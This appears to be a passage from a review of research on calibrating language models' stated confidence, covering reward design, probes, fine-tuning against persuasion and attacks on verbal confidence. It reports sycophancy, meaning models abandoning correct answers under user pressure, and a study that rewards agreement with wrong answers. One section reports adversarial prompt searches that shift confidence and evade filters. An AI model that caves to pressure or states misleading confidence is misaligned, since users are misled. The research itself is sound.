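Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model is sure of. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate stated confidence and called the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If *y* is 1 for a right answer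 and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

The penalty is the Brier score for a single answer. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81.

Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right. The reward is then 1 − (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and −*q*² otherwise, so the expected reward is

$$p\big[1 - (1-q)^2\big] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

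For any given answer, the model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence, *q*, equals its true chance of being right, *p*. A model that states *p* earns *p*² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer is right 60% of the time, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 90% earns 0.27. If another answer is right 80% of the time, stating 80% earns 0.64 on average.

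The reward for correctness is essential because, if training only penalized inaccurate confidence, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. RLCR gives that answer a score of 0, which is lower than the expected score for any answer that has some chance of being right and is given with honest confidence.

Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score here. The logarithmic score, for example, does not limit the penalty for a confident mistake. Under that rule, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 it would earn by being wrong on purpose.

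Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence. The table also gives averages for six other sets of questions, on trivia, maths, science and common sense.

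| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

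With the ordinary reward, the model's calibration error and AUROC were the same as if it had stated 100% confidence every time. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. On the other datasets, the error was less than half as large as with the ordinary reward, but at 0.21 it was still large. When the RLCR model gave several different answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%, although only one could be right.

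When Damani and colleagues trained the model on maths problems, RLCR also reduced calibration error compared with the ordinary reward, from 0.26 to 0.10 on maths and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. Adding a first stage in which the model imitated written analyses of uncertainty reduced the error on other subjects further, to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from writing about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the ordinary reward to write the same analysis, its HotpotQA error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

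Zong and colleagues found in *CritiCal* that their self-criticism prompt did not help, so they tried fine-tuning instead. For each of 2,000 questions, GPT-4o compared a small model's reasoning with a reference solution and explained whether the model's stated confidence was too high or too low. They then trained the small model to produce these critiques.

On multi-step factual questions, calibration error fell from 0.226 to 0.179 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.261 to 0.176 for a DeepSeek model of the same size. It hardly changed on one-step questions, perhaps because short answers contain little reasoning to criticise. Training on the multi-step questions also reduced Qwen's error on maths from 0.609 to 0.571, more than training on maths did.

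### What the training leaves out

The derivation of RLCR's reward holds for any probability *p*, including the probability that an answer is right after a user has objected to it. But a model learns only from the situations in its training, and RLCR's training used single questions with no user replies. That training never penalized the model for dropping a right answer after "You are wrong!" and stating 90% confidence in the new one. CritiCal's training did not include objections either, and neither study tested its models under pressure.

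RLCR might still help under pressure if the model has learned a general habit of looking for reasons to doubt an answer. But it may mostly have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, which would help little after an objection. Its calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on other questions, so at least some of what it learned seems specific to HotpotQA. An objection could cause a larger problem than a change of questions, because it can change the model's answer as well as the context.

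Developers could use the same reward in conversations that include objections. In the first section's example, uninformative objections cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 55%. If the model still stated 80% confidence, its average reward per question would be 0.55² − 0.25² = 0.24. Lowering its stated confidence to 55% would raise the average to 0.30, while keeping its original answers and 80% confidence would raise it to 0.64. The reward would therefore encourage the model to keep its answers when objections are uninformative, and to lower its stated confidence to match its reduced accuracy when it fails to do so.

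### A probe trained on objections

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the turn-by-turn calibration error ECE@T, did include objections in training. Their method, MTCal, trains a probe, a small separate network that uses a language model's internal activity to estimate confidence. Training the probe does not change the language model, so the model's answers and stated confidence stay the same.

The answers at each turn were sorted into groups by sequence likelihood, and the probe learned to output the share of right answers in each answer's group. A comparison probe was trained the same way, but with all the turns pooled. The table shows calibration error on TriviaQA before and after an objection.

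| Source of confidence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.220 → 0.417 | 0.436 → 0.582 | 0.264 → 0.309 |
| Probe trained on pooled turns | 0.066 → 0.213 | 0.080 → 0.145 | 0.147 → 0.164 |
| MTCal probe | 0.050 → 0.023 | 0.077 → 0.031 | 0.083 → 0.092 |

For Llama, the pooled probe had an error of 0.084 when Zhang and colleagues scored all turns together, which hid an error of 0.213 after the first objection. MTCal avoided this problem by learning a separate target for each turn.

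The calibration error of 0.023 does not show that the MTCal probe can tell which answers are wrong. If 45% of answers after an objection were right, a probe that always output 0.45 would have an error of 0. MTCal may have learned little more than that answers given after an objection are often wrong. The Brier score, which also reflects how well right answers are separated from wrong ones, improved much less than the calibration error. Over all turns, it was 0.278 for Llama's stated confidence, 0.222 for sequence likelihood and 0.200 for the probe. Some of that improvement could come from distinguishing first answers from later ones. AUROC calculated for each turn would have helped settle the question, but the study did not include AUROC.

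One conversation suggests that the probe responds to whether a model keeps or changes its answer. Llama correctly named Henry IV as the first king of the House of Lancaster, and the probe gave this answer a confidence of 0.65. As Llama repeated the answer through two objections, the probe's confidence rose to 0.69 and then 0.75. When Llama switched to Henry of Grosmont after another objection, the probe's confidence fell to 0.44. Changing an answer was usually a bad sign in these conversations, because the objections offered no evidence. The probe might give too little confidence to an answer that a model changed for a good reason.

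A probe trained on trivia worked almost as well on science questions and web searches, so it does not seem to depend on the subject. But the training and test conversations used the same eight critical messages, none of which was a threat, a compliment or a claim of expertise, so the probe might fail under other kinds of pressure. It also requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial models don't have.

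### Teaching a model to keep its answers

Huang and colleagues tested whether asking models for their confidence affects how well they resist persuasion. They also fine-tuned their six models to resist it. They trained each model on 400 conversations in which a model had abandoned a correct answer, teaching it to recognize the persuasive tactics and keep its answer. They then tested each model on another 100 such conversations.

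The table gives the resistance scores, where 100 means the model never changed a right answer to a wrong one. The second column shows the effect of instructing the model in the system prompt to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments", without fine-tuning.

| Model | No defence | Prompt only | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and asked for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
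| GPT-4o mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 | 30.5 |

GPT-4o mini resisted pressure almost perfectly after fine-tuning, but the prompt alone produced most of that improvement. Fine-tuning barely helped the two Llama models, which did better with the prompt. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service and used a method that takes less compute for the open models, so the difference may come from the training method rather than the models.

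The last column is the most relevant to stated confidence. Asking for confidence with each answer lowered the resistance score of fine-tuned Mistral from 79.3 to 51.2 and that of Qwen2.5 72B from 63.1 to 33.9. Even these scores overstate resistance, because an answer that was wrong from the start counts as resisted. When asked for confidence, fine-tuned Mistral got 79.1% of its first answers right, so a score of 51.2 means it gave up about 62% of those correct answers.

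These scores measure whether a model kept its answer, not whether its confidence was calibrated. A model that resisted every false argument could still state 99% confidence in answers that were right 80% of the time.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried to teach models to resist pressure without ignoring evidence. For each question, they wrote one passage supporting an opinion and another supporting the opposite. The model read one of the passages, sometimes along with a claim by a supposed authority that the first opinion was correct. The reward had five parts:

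- staying close to the answer the model gave without pressure after reading the same passage
- following the evidence in that passage
- adopting the opposite opinion when the passage supported it
- avoiding vague or automatic agreement
- staying factually correct in maths and physics

On Mohsin and colleagues' own test, seven models already kept their position under pressure in an average of 96.1% of factual cases, which left little room for improvement. Training raised the average to 97.2%. It helped more on an existing sycophancy test that used kinds of wrong suggestions the training had not covered. Five models gave the suggested answer 69% to 80% of the time before training and 53% to 64% afterwards. The results did not include a measure of confidence.

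The training also treats a model's unpressured answer as the standard, even when that answer is wrong. The method can therefore be used on questions of opinion, which have no answer key, but on factual questions it can reward a model for repeating its mistakes.

### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

If sycophancy damages calibration, training a model to be sycophantic should make its calibration worse. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this on Qwen3 8B. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, earned 0.2 for hedging, and lost 1 point for contradicting that answer. It could also earn up to half a point for confident wording.

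Sahoo then gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions without any user opinion and measured its token-probability confidence. Its calibration error was 0.103, compared with 0.097 before training and 0.099 for a version trained on correct answers to trivia questions. A difference as large as the one between 0.097 and 0.103 would often occur by chance (*p* = 0.38), so Sahoo did not find the "collapse" in the paper's title. Sahoo also adjusted each model's probabilities using a separate set of questions. After this correction, the sycophantic model's error was 0.042, lower than the original's 0.060 but slightly higher than the 0.037 of the version trained on trivia.

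The small effect may mean only that the training was too weak. Sahoo notes that the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts before training, and suggests that the model resisted the new reward. The test could also have missed damage to stated confidence, because the extra reward encouraged confident wording, which could make a model state higher confidence without changing the probabilities of the letters A to D.

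### Deliberate attacks on stated confidence

Unlike most users, an attacker may search systematically for prompt changes that alter a model's confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, used automated searches to lower the stated confidence of several models, mainly Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5. The most damaging attack lowered average confidence by about 30 percentage points on one set of questions. Typical effects were much smaller, with two attacks on the wording of the questions lowering confidence by about 6 and 8 points on average.

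The attacks also changed many answers, even though the search targeted only confidence. In a smaller test on GPT-4o, two attacks lowered average confidence by 5 and 7 points and changed 13% and 25% of the originally correct answers.

Stated confidence sometimes changed too little. Obadinma and Zhu also tried existing attacks designed to cause wrong answers. These made the models less accurate but lowered their confidence by 5% at most, so the confidence looked robust while its calibration probably got worse. When they removed words from questions one at a time in another test, average confidence stayed within about 15% of its original level even after most of the question was gone, so users could learn little from it.

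Most defences against the attacks failed. Rewording a prompt or randomly changing it before giving it to the model did little to undo the attacks, and also changed the model's confidence when there was no attack. Filters for suspicious text missed most of the attacked prompts.

Obadinma and Zhu tested only attacks that lowered confidence. Raising confidence in wrong answers could do more harm, although the models they tested usually stated such high confidence that there was little room to raise it. The study did not include models trained for calibration, so it does not show whether RLCR would make stated confidence harder to manipulate.

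### Resisting valid corrections

Training a model to resist pressure could also make it ignore users who are right. In the conversations that Huang and colleagues used for fine-tuning, the model always started with the right answer and the user always argued for a wrong one, so an objection always meant that the first answer was right. If developers applied RLCR's reward to such conversations, the model would maximize it by stating 100% confidence in its first answer after every objection.

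A model trained only on false objections would be badly miscalibrated for ordinary users. In the earlier example of an adviser who is right 70% of the time, 24 of the 38 disputed answers (63%) are right. The model would state 100% confidence in all 38, so it would be 37 points overconfident.

A test that uses only false arguments would not reveal the problem, because a model that ignored users completely would get a perfect score. Yet that model could end up with more wrong answers than one that gives way easily. In the persuasion experiment by Tan and colleagues, GPT-4o kept only 48.9% of its right answers but accepted 85.3% of valid corrections, so its final accuracy on academic questions was

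$$0.559 \times 0.489 + 0.441 \times 0.853 \approx 0.65.$$

A model that never changed its answers would have stayed at GPT-4o's initial 55.9%. But the simulated user was unusually helpful in that it argued for the right answer whenever GPT-4o was wrong. With users who rarely know the answer, a model that never changed its answers would do better. How much a model should resist therefore depends on how often users are right and whether it can tell when they are.

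Zhang and colleagues also built a bias towards the first answer into ConfChat, a method that uses their probe to choose a model's words. After an objection, ConfChat adds each candidate word's score from the first turn to its score from the current turn, which favours the original answer whatever the user says. This kept accuracy fairly steady when the objections were uninformative, but they did not test whether it also made models reject good evidence.

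Mohsin and colleagues found that a model can learn to resist pressure without learning to follow evidence more closely. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with and without a reward for adopting the opposite opinion when the evidence supported it. Removing this reward barely affected how far pressure shifted the model's answers (0.037 compared with 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1). But it greatly reduced how strongly the answers contradicted each other when the evidence was reversed, from 0.421 to 0.243. Before training, this contradiction score was 0.300 on factual questions and 0.210 on questions of opinion. Without the reward, the model therefore followed the evidence about as weakly as it had before training, although a test of resistance alone would have made the training look successful.

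Even the full reward gives no weight to expertise. Mohsin and colleagues count a user's drug data as evidence but treat "As a doctor, you should agree with me" as pure pressure, which should not change the model's answer. But even an unverified claim can deserve some weight, as in the earlier example of claimed expertise. A model that fully met their standard would stay just as confident in a dose after a pharmacist called it wrong without explaining why.
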